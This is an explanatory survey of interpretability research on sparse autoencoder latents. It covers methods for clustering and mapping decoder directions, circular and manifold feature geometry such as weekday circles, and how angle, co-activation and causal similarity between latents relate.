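Sometimes a map shows no structure. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) trained SAEs with 4,608 latents on the 1,152-dimensional activations of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Every UMAP of the decoder directions was a featureless cloud. The paper attributes this to the latents' near-perpendicular directions, whose average cosine was 0.0007, but that average is weak evidence against clusters. If the latents formed groups of ten, with cosines of 0.5 within each group and 0 elsewhere, the average would be only about 0.001.

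The paper's second measurement is more convincing. Pairs of latents from the same co-activation group had cosines only 0.075 standard deviations higher than pairs from different groups, yet each group formed a visible community in the co-activation graph. Features can therefore be organised even when a map of their directions shows no structure.

### Dividing the graph into clusters

Spectral clustering looks for a way to cut the graph that removes little link weight without leaving any group too small. For two groups A and B, it approximately minimises

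cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(A, B)/vol(B)

The cut is the total weight of the links between the groups, and a group's volume is the sum of its members' link weights. For example, two triangles of latents might have links of weight 1 within each triangle and a single link of weight 0.1 between them. If we separate the triangles, dividing the cut by each group's volume and adding the results gives 0.1/6.1 + 0.1/6.1, or about 0.03. If we instead split off a single latent that isn't on the joining link, the sum is 2/2 + 2/10.2, or about 1.2.

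Finding the best cut exactly is impractical for a large graph. The method instead computes eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph (the normalised Laplacian), uses them as coordinates, and groups nearby points with k-means, a simple clustering algorithm (*No Clustering, No Routing*, 2025). You normally choose the number of clusters in advance, and the method assigns every latent to one. In the lobe experiment, this produced two or three very large clusters.

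HDBSCAN doesn't need a number of clusters and can leave latents out. It works roughly as follows:

1. Measure how crowded each latent's surroundings are, using the distance to, say, its third-nearest neighbour. This is the latent's core distance.
2. Replace the distance between two latents with the largest of three numbers: the actual distance and the two core distances. This moves latents in sparse regions away from everything else.
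3. Link all the latents into a tree using the shortest of these new distances, then remove the links from longest to shortest so that the tree breaks into smaller and smaller groups.
4. Keep the groups that are large enough and hold together over a wide range of distances. Label everything else noise.

HDBSCAN can find clusters of different densities, but it works poorly when all the distances are similar, as is common in high-dimensional spaces. For this reason, *Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements* (2026) ran UMAP on its text embeddings before HDBSCAN. SAE dictionaries have the same problem, since most pairs of latents are nearly perpendicular and so about 1.41 apart. Running UMAP first creates denser regions for HDBSCAN to find, but some of them may be artifacts of UMAP.

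### Most features as noise

In the post *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, a group called Team Steer used HDBSCAN to cluster SAE decoder directions by cosine similarity for every layer of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. The group plotted the results with UMAP. In one set of runs, the minimum cluster size was three features.

HDBSCAN labelled more than 90% of the features as noise at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. It did better on GPT-2 small, but even at the best layer, layer 4, it clustered only about 35% of the features. Team Steer had hoped to filter out dead latents or features for the start and end of a text by finding them in the noise group, but the group was far too large for that. "Noise" only means that a feature isn't in a dense enough region, so even a clear feature with no close neighbours would get the label.

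The clusters that the group describes are still striking:

| Layer of GPT-2 small | Features in the cluster | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | North, south, east, west and northeast |
| 5 | 5 | The word "side" in different senses |
| 5 | 8 | Days of the week and "yesterday" |
| 8 | 11 | Cooking and recipes |

The compass features are spread through the list, with index numbers from 3,341 to 21,963. The "side" cluster shows that directions can also group features by word rather than meaning, since a side of an argument has little to do with the side of a house.

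The cooking cluster is harder to judge. Some of its features have descriptions about olive oil or baking, and others about punctuation, numbers or spatial relationships. Team Steer concludes that the cluster reveals a purpose missing from the individual descriptions. That could be right, since recipes contain many numbers and punctuation marks. But a language model summarising 11 features, several of them about food, may well produce the label "cooking" even if the rest don't belong. Team Steer also chose which clusters to present, so the examples don't show how many of the other clusters make sense.

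### Ball Mapper and the case for smaller maps

Ball Mapper groups features by their positions in the original space rather than in a flat layout. You choose a radius, pick a feature, and draw a ball of that radius around it. Then you pick a feature that no ball covers yet and repeat until every feature is in at least one ball. *ballmapper* (2026) illustrates this with a data set that takes 21 balls to cover. Each ball becomes a point in a graph, and two points are linked if their balls share a feature.

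Suppose four directions lie in a plane at 0, 20, 40 and 100 degrees, and the radius is 25 degrees. If you start at 0, the first ball covers 0 and 20, the second covers 20 and 40, and the third covers only 100. The graph has two linked points and an isolated one. If you start at 20, one ball covers the first three directions, and the graph has two unlinked points. Ball Mapper works from the original distances, but the graph still depends on the radius and on the order in which you pick the centres.

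Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, built Ball Mapper into a tool called SAE Semantic Explorer. They argue against plotting a whole dictionary with UMAP because the points overlap, the compression creates false neighbours and separates real ones, and many features are too unclear to be worth plotting. Their tool instead starts from lists of concepts, one with 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals, and the other with 1,683 academic topics.

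For each concept, the tool finds features of Gemma 2 2B whose written descriptions are similar to the concept's name. It searches about 65,000 features at each of 26 layers and shows the matches in a UMAP and a Ball Mapper graph side by side. By default, it shrinks the balls until none contains more than five features, so small groups in the graph are partly due to that limit.

One of the study's aims was to test how well cosine similarity corresponds to similarity in meaning. The evidence consists of examples, with no overall measure:

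- Three features about music albums shared a ball. Two of them were true nearest neighbours, but UMAP distorted how close they were.
- One ball contained features for sugar, honey and bees, at the boundary between food and animals.
- Features for food and electronic devices were mixed together at layer 0 and clearly separated by layer 25.
- A search for "fox" kept finding features about Fox News, and their nearest neighbour was a feature for "wolf".

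Most of these examples fit the idea that close features have related meanings. The last is odd, and could mean that the "Fox News" description is incomplete or that the word "fox" explains the link. Such examples are easier to find in this tool than in a full dictionary, because it includes only features whose descriptions match a list of related concepts.

The album example supports the objection to UMAP because it shows a specific error that you can detect from the original distances. But with a concept list, you can only find topics that someone thought to include. A map of the whole dictionary is still useful for noticing an unexpected topic, provided that you check its neighbours in the original space.

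### Computing a new order from the directions

A one-dimensional map is a list, and you can use it to renumber the latents without changing what the SAE computes. Sorting the earlier three directions by angle gives d₁, d₃, d₂, the order that scored highest on the permutation test. A real dictionary sorted this way would probably score very high too, but only because its order came from the directions.

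A study of SAEs for GPT-2 small and GPT-4 used this approach to look for separate subspaces, groups of dimensions that different sets of latents use. It used singular value decomposition to compute a set of perpendicular axes for the encoder rows. It then described each latent by the size of its component along each axis, ignoring signs, and used a one-dimensional UMAP to place latents with similar profiles next to each other.

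The sorted matrix showed two groups with a fuzzy boundary. About 25% of the latents mostly used one quarter of the dimensions, and the rest mostly used the other three quarters. Latents in the smaller group fired on fewer than 100 different tokens, while some in the larger group fired on up to 1,000. The smaller group also had longer encoder rows, which may have helped the method separate the two groups.

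*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* repeated the procedure on the decoders of its own SAEs and found no meaningful blocks. It also found none with reverse Cuthill–McKee, an algorithm that reorders a matrix to bring its important entries close to the diagonal. Its SAEs were trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts, so the finding doesn't contradict the earlier one, but it shows that not every dictionary has the two groups.

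The new index numbers reflect a kind of similarity that ignores signs, so a latent pointing along (1, 0) and another pointing along (−1, 0) have identical profiles and would end up side by side, despite a cosine of −1. Sorting by cosine would avoid this, but a list still gives each latent at most two immediate neighbours. A list also has to cut any circle, so if the days of the week lie on one, some pair of consecutive days will end up at opposite ends.

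### Checking a map or a clustering

The simplest check on a map is to compare each latent's 15 nearest neighbours on the map with its 15 nearest in the original space. In a random layout of 16,384 latents, about 0.1% of the neighbours would match. An overlap of 30% would be far better than chance, but 70% of the neighbours on the map would still be wrong.

If you have labels, you can compare those too. *A vision foundation model for single-cell biology via spatial gene cartography* (2026) measured how often a cell's 15 nearest neighbours shared its type, in the original space and on a UMAP. On each data set, it used the same UMAP settings for all four models it compared, so that no model's layout would look better because of its settings.

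*Beyond Accuracy* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2026) used UMAP only to explore the features of a model that detects suicidal thoughts in text. For its quantitative results, it measured the cosine distance between the average representation of posts on a topic and that of unrelated posts. This is more reliable than reading distances off a UMAP plot, which distorts them, but it compares texts, not features, so it can't confirm that the clusters of features are real.

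Rerunning the method with different random seeds and settings is also worthwhile. *No Clustering, No Routing* ran the Louvain clustering algorithm 100 times and kept the result with the highest score. This protects against an unlucky run, but you would have to compare the 100 results to learn whether the clusters are stable. Reruns would also help test claims about how maps change between layers. Team Steer thought that its maps of layers 1 to 3 of GPT-2 small looked alike, as did those of layers 4 to 6. Without several maps of the same layer, it is hard to know how much of the difference between the two groups of layers comes from UMAP.

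Another check is to run the whole procedure on data with no real clusters. You can replace the decoder columns with random directions that have the same overall spread, or keep the real directions and assign them to clusters at random. Levinson (2026) used random assignment in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, with an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Levinson grouped latents that lay close to a shared low-dimensional subspace, then looked for clusters whose activations formed a shape with three or more corners. Thirteen real clusters passed the screening, compared with three random clusters of matching sizes.

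A later test checked whether texts near different corners led the model to make different predictions about the next token. All 13 real clusters passed, but so did all three random ones. Without the random clusters, the result would have looked like strong support.

Finally, a cluster's name should help predict something about texts that were not used to choose it. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, GPT-4o wrote one description for each family of features that fired together, then used it to predict which abstracts would activate the family. The median F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions, ranged from 0.73 to 0.86 across six SAEs. However, only 23% to 41% of the features belonged to a family that passed the paper's threshold for a clear meaning. Levinson's clusters did worse. One language model named the corners, a second tried to match new texts to those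 names, and five of the 13 clusters failed even a lenient threshold.

The same kind of test could settle the question about the cooking cluster. You could run GPT-2 small on new recipes and on other texts with just as many numbers and punctuation marks, such as price lists and assembly instructions. If the "punctuation" features fire equally often on both, they probably aren't cooking features.

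## What shapes do groups of features form?

Some groups of features form recognisable shapes, such as a circle for the days of the week, and a list of similar pairs can't show this. Suppose that a dictionary has one latent for each day, and you list every pair with a cosine above 0.4. The list contains Monday and Tuesday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and so on round to Sunday and Monday. At least two arrangements would produce it:

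- The seven directions stand at equal angles around a circle. Neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, and all other pairs have negative cosines.
- Neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.5, and all other pairs are perpendicular.

The first arrangement fits in a plane, while the second needs seven dimensions. You can only tell them apart by looking at the whole group at once.

### Finding the days of the week

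Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for shapes in SAEs for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Their method has three steps:

1. Cluster the latents by the cosines between their decoder directions.
2. Run the SAE on text, set every latent outside one cluster to zero, and decode the result. This gives the part of each activation that the cluster accounts for. Skip any token on which the whole cluster is silent.
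3. Plot these partial reconstructions along their principal components, which are the perpendicular directions in which the points vary most, in descending order.

The plots therefore depend on both the latents' directions and how strongly they fire together on real text. At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, one cluster's plot showed the days of the week in order around a circle. Other clusters' plots showed similar circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first measured how strongly the cluster was active. The radius of the circle grows with that activity, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

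Two latents could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active on most inputs. Engels and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty instead favours many latents, each pointing towards its own part of the circle. Neighbouring latents then have high cosine similarity, so the clustering step puts the circle's latents in one cluster.

A flat cloud of points may be made up of simpler features rather than a single two-dimensional one. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if you can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two statistically independent parts, or if it mixes cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Latitude and longitude could be an example of the first kind, and dog breeds, each with its own axis, could be an example of the second. A circle is neither kind. Its coordinates aren't independent, because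 a point on a unit circle with a horizontal coordinate of 1 must have a vertical coordinate of 0.

The researchers turned both conditions into scores and ranked 1,000 clusters from GPT-2 small. The days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The months fell to 105th when the scores were combined differently. The scores can shorten a search, but someone still has to inspect the plots, and the method may miss shapes with more than two dimensions.

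### Does the model use the circle?

Engels and colleagues gave the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is", and similar ones about months.

| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, so a circle in a plot is no proof that a model calculates with it.

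For the other two models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to a circle, with day number α at (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point and replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

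These experiments used planes fitted to labelled questions, so the researchers repeated the test with the plane their SAE clustering had found at layer 8 of Mistral. After the change, the new answer's score (logit) was on average 2.01 higher than the original answer's, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. Both planes came from layer 8, but the SAE's plane also worked at layer 6, where it gave the new answer a lead of 2.32 and the fitted plane had almost no effect.

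This is good evidence that the position on the circle is enough to determine the answer when the rest of the activation stays at its average. It doesn't rule out the model also storing the day elsewhere.

### A ring or seven points?

If the circle represents time continuously, the space between Monday and Tuesday should mean something. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" moved it towards Sunday. However, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. Their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B:

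- Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases that had nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", moved it by a similar amount.
- Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Steps of the same length outside the plane of the circle, along the difference between "early" and "late", changed it by one to two hours.
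- In sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", uncertainty moved the activation towards the centre of the circle. It didn't move it from one day's angle to the other's.
- In about 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, the days looked widely scattered at first. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Without that shift, the days formed seven distinct clusters.

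Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the circle at layer 2 and measured the effect on later layers. The later activations changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. The same movement at layer 28 changed the output more smoothly, so a smooth response near the end of a model is weak evidence for a continuous representation. The uneven response at layer 2 is weaker evidence than the other results because much of it involved the scores for weekday names, though some of it remained when the researchers excluded those names.

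The clock-time results are hard to reconcile with a continuous circle of time. But weekdays are separate categories to begin with, so the same may not hold for colours or temperatures. Character counts are a better candidate for a continuous shape. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. They found that the model represents character counts along curved, low-dimensional manifolds, which families of sparse features divide into sections. They compare these features to place cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

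### Parallelograms

Differences between directions can also have meaning. In the classic example, the step from "man" to "woman" is similar to the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words form an approximate parallelogram. If the two steps have the same direction but different lengths, the words form a trapezoid.

Li and colleagues looked for such shapes in Gemma 2 2B by clustering the differences between all pairs of vectors. If a relation such as country to capital has its own direction, the differences for that relation should fall into one cluster. The search found mostly noise among SAE decoder directions.

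To find out why, they turned to the model's own activations in an early layer, using pairs of words with known relations. Even there, most of the candidates were far from being parallelograms or trapezoids. The largest source of variation at layer 0 was word length. To see how this could hide a relation, suppose one coordinate is a word's number of letters and another is 0 for countries and 1 for capitals. The steps are then

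Austria to Vienna: (6 − 7, 1 − 0) = (−1, 1)

Switzerland to Bern: (4 − 11, 1 − 0) = (−7, 1)

Their cosine is only 0.8, although the relation is identical. Without the first coordinate, both steps are 1 and match exactly.

Li and colleagues removed such distractor directions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions along which the data varies a lot between groups and little within them. The parallelograms and trapezoids became much clearer. But they used the relation labels to choose the directions, so some improvement on the same word pairs was almost guaranteed. They also used activations, so the result doesn't establish that the SAE's decoder directions contain hidden parallelograms.

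### The shape of the whole dictionary

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues treated all the decoder directions in an SAE as one cloud of points and measured its variance along each principal component. The variance of the nth component falls roughly as a power law, nˢ, where s is the slope on a graph with logarithmic axes. In a perfectly round cloud, the variance would be the same in every direction.

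| Layer of Gemma 2 2B | Slope | Variance of the 100th component, as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.24 | 33% |
| 12 | −0.47 | 11% |
| 24 | −0.25 | 32% |

The last column is calculated from the slopes. For 16,384 random directions in the same space, the share would be about 90%. The cloud is therefore elongated in every layer in the table, most of all in the middle layers. This affects how to interpret cosines, because unrelated latents have larger cosines in an elongated cloud.

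Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer components, but they found that the power law was much weaker in the model's activations than in the SAE's directions. If compression by the model fully explained the power law, we would expect it to be clear in the activations too.

### Building a circle from straight directions

A latent's activation can't be negative, so one latent alone can only produce points along a straight ray. Several latents together can produce a curve. For example, four latents that point right, up, left and down can produce a circle of radius 1. The point at 30 degrees is 0.87 times the right direction plus 0.5 times the up direction. As the point moves round the circle, one activation falls while another rises, and no more than two latents are ever active.

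An SAE can also use more latents. If they are evenly spaced with a gap of δ radians, and each point activates only the two nearest, the activations needed for an exact reconstruction add up to an average of

tan(δ/2) / (δ/2)

With only one active latent per point, the reconstruction isn't exact, but its error shrinks as the directions get closer together.

| Latents | Cosine between neighbours | Average total activation with two active | Average squared error with one active |
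|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.006 |

Extra latents therefore lower the sparsity penalty or the error by less and less. Michaud and colleagues saw this when they trained small ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. As the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, the SAEs divided the circle into smaller arcs and the loss fell slightly.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

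Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** one small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on the manifold closely. The group can't have more latents than the flat space containing the manifold has dimensions.
- **Shattering:** different parts of the manifold activate nearly separate sets of latents.
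- **Dilution:** the sets overlap substantially, but no group small enough to count as capture accounts for the whole manifold.

They use "tiling" for both shattering and dilution. A circle is a one-dimensional curve, but it lies in a plane, so capturing it takes two latents. Two are enough even without negative activations, because the decoder's bias can move the origin. With a bias of (−1, −1), activations of 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ trace out the whole circle. The four-latent solution above, which has a direction for each side of each axis, works as a set of coordinates but has too many latents to meet the strict definition.

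When an SAE captures a circle with two latents, the latents may be perpendicular, so clustering by decoder cosine could put them in different groups. The cluster-then-project method is therefore better suited to circles that an SAE has tiled. Even then, latents for distant parts of the same manifold may be dissimilar, and Bhalla and colleagues prefer to group latents by their firing patterns.

An ideal encoder will provably capture a manifold if its reconstruction error is low enough, the dictionary contains a suitable group of k latents, and no two directions in the dictionary are too similar. For a manifold in a k-dimensional space, the largest cosine between any two directions must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle. Real dictionaries often break this condition with pairs whose cosines are above 0.7, so the proof is no reason to expect capture in practice.

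To see what training does, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They placed each manifold in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space, then made each data point by adding points from four of the manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on the data and varied K, the number of active latents, from 3 to 25.

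For each manifold, they chose the few latents whose directions best explained it and measured how much of it those latents could reconstruct. Capture was best around K = 4. The manifolds were more shattered below that and more diluted well above it. Even the best score can't mean complete capture, because the eight shapes need 2.6 dimensions each on average, so reconstructing four of them exactly would typically take more than ten active latents.

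The same study then tested five types of real SAEs at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B: standard SAEs with a penalty on total activation, JumpReLU, TopK, Matryoshka, and BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch instead of the number for each input. The concepts included colours, temperatures, ages, days and years.

None of the five types came close to capture on average. The reconstructions kept improving as the researchers added latents, and levelled off only when the number of latents was much larger than the manifold's dimension, which they classify as dilution. Their method adds latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explains most of what remains, so it could miss a smaller group that works well together. But the individual latents also looked more like detectors for parts of a manifold than like coordinates. Among the latents for years, some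 responded to the last digit and so fired every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from Goodfire, where many of the researchers work, describes a temperature curve where a latent labelled as cold weather fires at one end and one labelled as extreme heat fires at the other.

Someone reading these two labels separately would learn that the model distinguishes cold from heat, but not that it places temperatures along a curve. Changing a single latent may also push an activation off the curve instead of along it, which Bhalla and colleagues give as one reason steering with individual latents often works poorly.

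Another option is to train an autoencoder whose basic units aren't single directions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* uses groups of latents as units. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, multiply two dot products to get each latent's activation:

f(x) = (l · x)(r · x)

If l and r both point along the first axis, the activation is x₁². Adding a second latent for x₂² gives x₁² + x₂², which has the same value everywhere on a circle around the origin. Combinations of such latents can describe curved shapes directly, and researchers can study these shapes from the weights without running any text through the model. For example, Dooms and Gauderis found an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year. They describe their work as an initial step.

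### Why a larger SAE might tile instead of learning more

If extra latents keep improving the reconstruction of a common manifold, training might spend them there and leave rarer features out. Michaud and colleagues worked out when this would happen. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. If feature i occurs on a fraction pᵢ of inputs and gets nᵢ latents, the expected loss is

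Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on that feature when it occurs. A feature that is simply on or off needs one latent, and a second adds nothing. A manifold may keep benefiting. For example, suppose that a circle occurs on 10% of inputs and one more latent would reduce its loss by 0.01. The average loss would fall by 0.001. If the latent instead represented a new feature that occurs on one input in 10,000, and reduced its loss from 1 to 0.1, the average would fall by only 0.00009. The best use of the latent is to tile the circle more finely.

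To study this at scale, they assume that pᵢ is proportional to i^−(1+α) when features are in order of frequency, and that L(n) is proportional to n^−β. A large α means that features quickly become rare, and a small β means that extra latents keep helping for a long time. If β is larger than α, the number of features learned grows in proportion to N, the number of latents. If β is smaller, it grows only as

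N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For instance, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, doubling the SAE's size would increase the number of features it learns by about 62%. One manifold can be enough to cause the problem. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents learned just 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real SAEs, because nobody knows the true values of α and β. They estimated α from how often latents fire in Gemma Scope. The frequencies fell with slopes of −0.57 to −0.74 on a graph with logarithmic axes, and from this they suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), so those slopes would make α negative, which the theory doesn't allow. They measured a β of about 0.05 on artificial spheres of six to eight dimensions.

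The strongest evidence against large-scale tiling comes from manifolds whose points vary in intensity. When the distance from the origin ranged from 0.5 to 2, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. This may be because of how the encoder works. A ReLU latent with no bias fires on half of the plane, as the four-latent solution requires. To fire on a narrower arc, it needs a threshold, but the width of the arc then changes with intensity. A threshold that makes the latent fire within 45 degrees of its direction at a radius of 1 makes it fire within about 69 degrees at a radius of 2 and never at a radius of 0.5.

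The weekday and month circles vary in intensity, which is why they look like cones. This variation and the scarcity of near-identical working latents in Gemma Scope make runaway tiling less likely in language models. Dilution in Llama-3.1-8B is consistent with this, since an SAE can spread a manifold over more latents than necessary without using thousands.

### Where the shapes come from

A circle can arise from how often words appear together. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) start by observing that how often two months occur near each other, relative to chance, depends mainly on the time between them. This relative frequency is about the same for January and March as for June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves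 the relative frequency about the same.

They first consider word embeddings, whose dot products approximate

log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. With translation symmetry, each row of the table of dot products for the months is the previous row shifted by one place. The principal components of any such table are sine and cosine waves. If similarity fades steadily with time, the slowest waves are the largest, so the first two components are

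(cos θ, sin θ)

where θ is the time of year. This is a circle with the months in order. Faster waves produce smaller ripples in the remaining dimensions.

The second arrangement of weekdays at the start of this section has the same symmetry. Its seven directions span seven dimensions, but a plot of their first two principal components, which capture about 65% of the variance, would still show a perfect circle. A circular plot therefore does not prove that a group of features lies in a plane.

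The theory also predicts that historical years form an open, rippled curve, because they don't wrap around, and that the positions of places along the main components change slowly across a map. Karkada and colleagues found that these predictions agree well with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal activations of language models.

The circle of months survived in the word embeddings even after every co-occurrence between two months was removed from the data. The proposed explanation is that many other words depend on the season. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so these words carry enough information to put the months in order. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

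Parallelograms may have a similar origin. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier work that found parallelograms arise when words differ in separate, weakly correlated attributes, such as gender and royalty. A continuous attribute like time of year produces a curve instead.

Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders on artificial features whose correlations followed the pattern of points on a ring, a figure of eight or a sphere. With two or three dimensions, autoencoders with a ReLU arranged the features much as purely linear ones did, following the main correlations. With more dimensions, such as eight, they relied increasingly on the ReLU to remove interference, and their arrangements diverged from the linear ones.

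Co-occurrence can explain where the words for months or weekdays lie, but not whether a model uses the space between them. This explanation is therefore compatible with the seven separate weekday states that Gupta and colleagues found. The proofs apply to word embeddings, which give each word a single vector, whereas a language model can adjust a word's representation to its context. "May", for example, can be a month or a verb. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that it meant the month, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer. Their theory doesn't yet explain this.

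## When do angle, co-activation and causal effect disagree?

Angle, co-activation and causal effect are separate properties of a pair of latents, although training links them to some extent. Two latents can write in the same direction but never fire on the same token, or always fire together but write in perpendicular directions. In either case, removing one latent might or might not change the model's output in the same way as removing the other.

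### Three ways to compare two latents

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* defines a similarity for each property. Decoder similarity is the familiar cosine between dᵢ and dⱼ. Activation similarity compares how strongly the two latents fire across a sample of tokens:

co-activation = mean(zᵢzⱼ) / √(mean(zᵢ²) × mean(zⱼ²))

Suppose two latents have activations of (2, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2, 0) on four tokens. The mean product is 1 and both mean squares are 1.25, so their co-activation is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Because activations are never negative, co-activation ranges from 0, when the latents never fire on the same token, to 1, when their activations are always proportional.

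Causal similarity requires an intervention. Remove latent i's contribution from the activation x, and record how the output F changes:

eᵢ = F(x − zᵢdᵢ) − F(x)

If F gives the model's scores for every possible next token, eᵢ lists the change in each score. The similarity is then

causal similarity = mean(eᵢ · eⱼ) / √(mean(‖eᵢ‖²) × mean(‖eⱼ‖²))

Angle, co-activation and causal effect are all measured here as cosines. Angle compares two latents' decoder vectors, co-activation compares their lists of activations, and causal effect compares the lists of output changes from removing each latent. The causal-effect cosine ranges from 1, when removing either latent always pushes the output the same way, to −1, when the effects are always opposite.

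### The extreme cases

The same paper proves that neither decoder cosine nor co-activation constrains the other, even in an SAE that reconstructs its input exactly. Suppose every activation has the form zg, where g is a fixed direction of length 1 and z is a positive strength. Two latents could share the decoder column g, with one active only when z is at most 2 and the other only when z is above 2, giving them a cosine of 1 and a co-activation of 0.

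A ReLU encoder couldn't produce exactly this pair, because it can't pass z through unchanged up to 2 and then switch off. But real activations contain other directions that the encoder can use to distinguish contexts, so feature splitting can produce something similar. If a larger dictionary replaces one latent with four that share its direction and divide its activity equally, each of the four has a co-activation of 0.5 with the original and 0 with the other three.

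For the opposite extreme, suppose every activation vector is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. Two latents with these directions, each with activation z, reconstruct the vector exactly. The directions have a cosine of 0, but the latents have a co-activation of 1.

Pressure for sparsity favours merging the perpendicular pair, as with the redundant latents discussed earlier, but not the pair that shares a direction.

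### Causal similarity with a linear readout

Suppose the output is a linear function of the activation, F(x) = Wx plus a constant. Removing latent i then changes the output by −zᵢWdᵢ. When you substitute this into the definition of causal similarity, the activations and the directions separate into two factors:

causal similarity = co-activation × cos(Wdᵢ, Wdⱼ)

The last factor is the cosine between the directions after the readout transforms them, which can differ greatly from the original cosine. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but a readout that adds the two coordinates gives 1 for both, so their cosine after the readout is 1. The directions of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) are only about 11 degrees apart, but a readout that ignores the first coordinate gives 0.1 and −0.1, which have a cosine of −1. If two latents with these directions had a co-activation of 0.8, their causal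 similarity under this readout would be −0.8.

The formula also shows that causal similarity can't be larger in size than co-activation. It is 0 for latents that never fire on the same input, even with a nonlinear readout, because removing a silent latent changes nothing. So the full-stop latents mentioned earlier could all promote capital letters and still have a causal similarity of 0 with one another, because they fire in different contexts. The cosine after the readout, used on its own, is a better test of whether latents do the same thing when they fire.

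The layers that follow an SAE in a language model aren't linear, so the formula is only an approximation. It works best when each latent's contribution is small and the model responds to changes similarly on every token. Removing latents one at a time can also hide their effects. For example, if the output is 1 whenever at least one of two latents is active, removing either one alone from a token where both are active changes nothing, but removing both changes the output to 0.

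### What training rules out

Training doesn't produce every dictionary that could reconstruct the data. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that the best dictionary must meet when the loss combines reconstruction error with a penalty on total activation. For a single pair of latents, the main condition amounts to

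1 − M/μ ≤ cos(d₁, d₂) ≤ 1 − m/μ

Here μ is latent 2's mean activation, and m and M are its lowest and highest activations on tokens where latent 1 is off. For example, if latent 2 has a mean of 1 and never falls below 0.4 while latent 1 is off, the cosine between their directions can be at most 0.6. If the cosine were higher, training could lower the loss by partly merging the two latents.

The perpendicular latents that always fire together break this rule. Whenever latent 1 is off, latent 2 is off too, so m and M are both 0 and the rule would require a cosine of 1. But most pairs of rare latents satisfy the rule at any angle. Both latents are off on some tokens, so m is 0 and there is no upper limit. If latent 2 also reaches at least twice its mean while latent 1 is off, there is no lower limit either. The rule therefore excludes some combinations of angle and joint activity, but you usually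 can't use it to infer one from the other.

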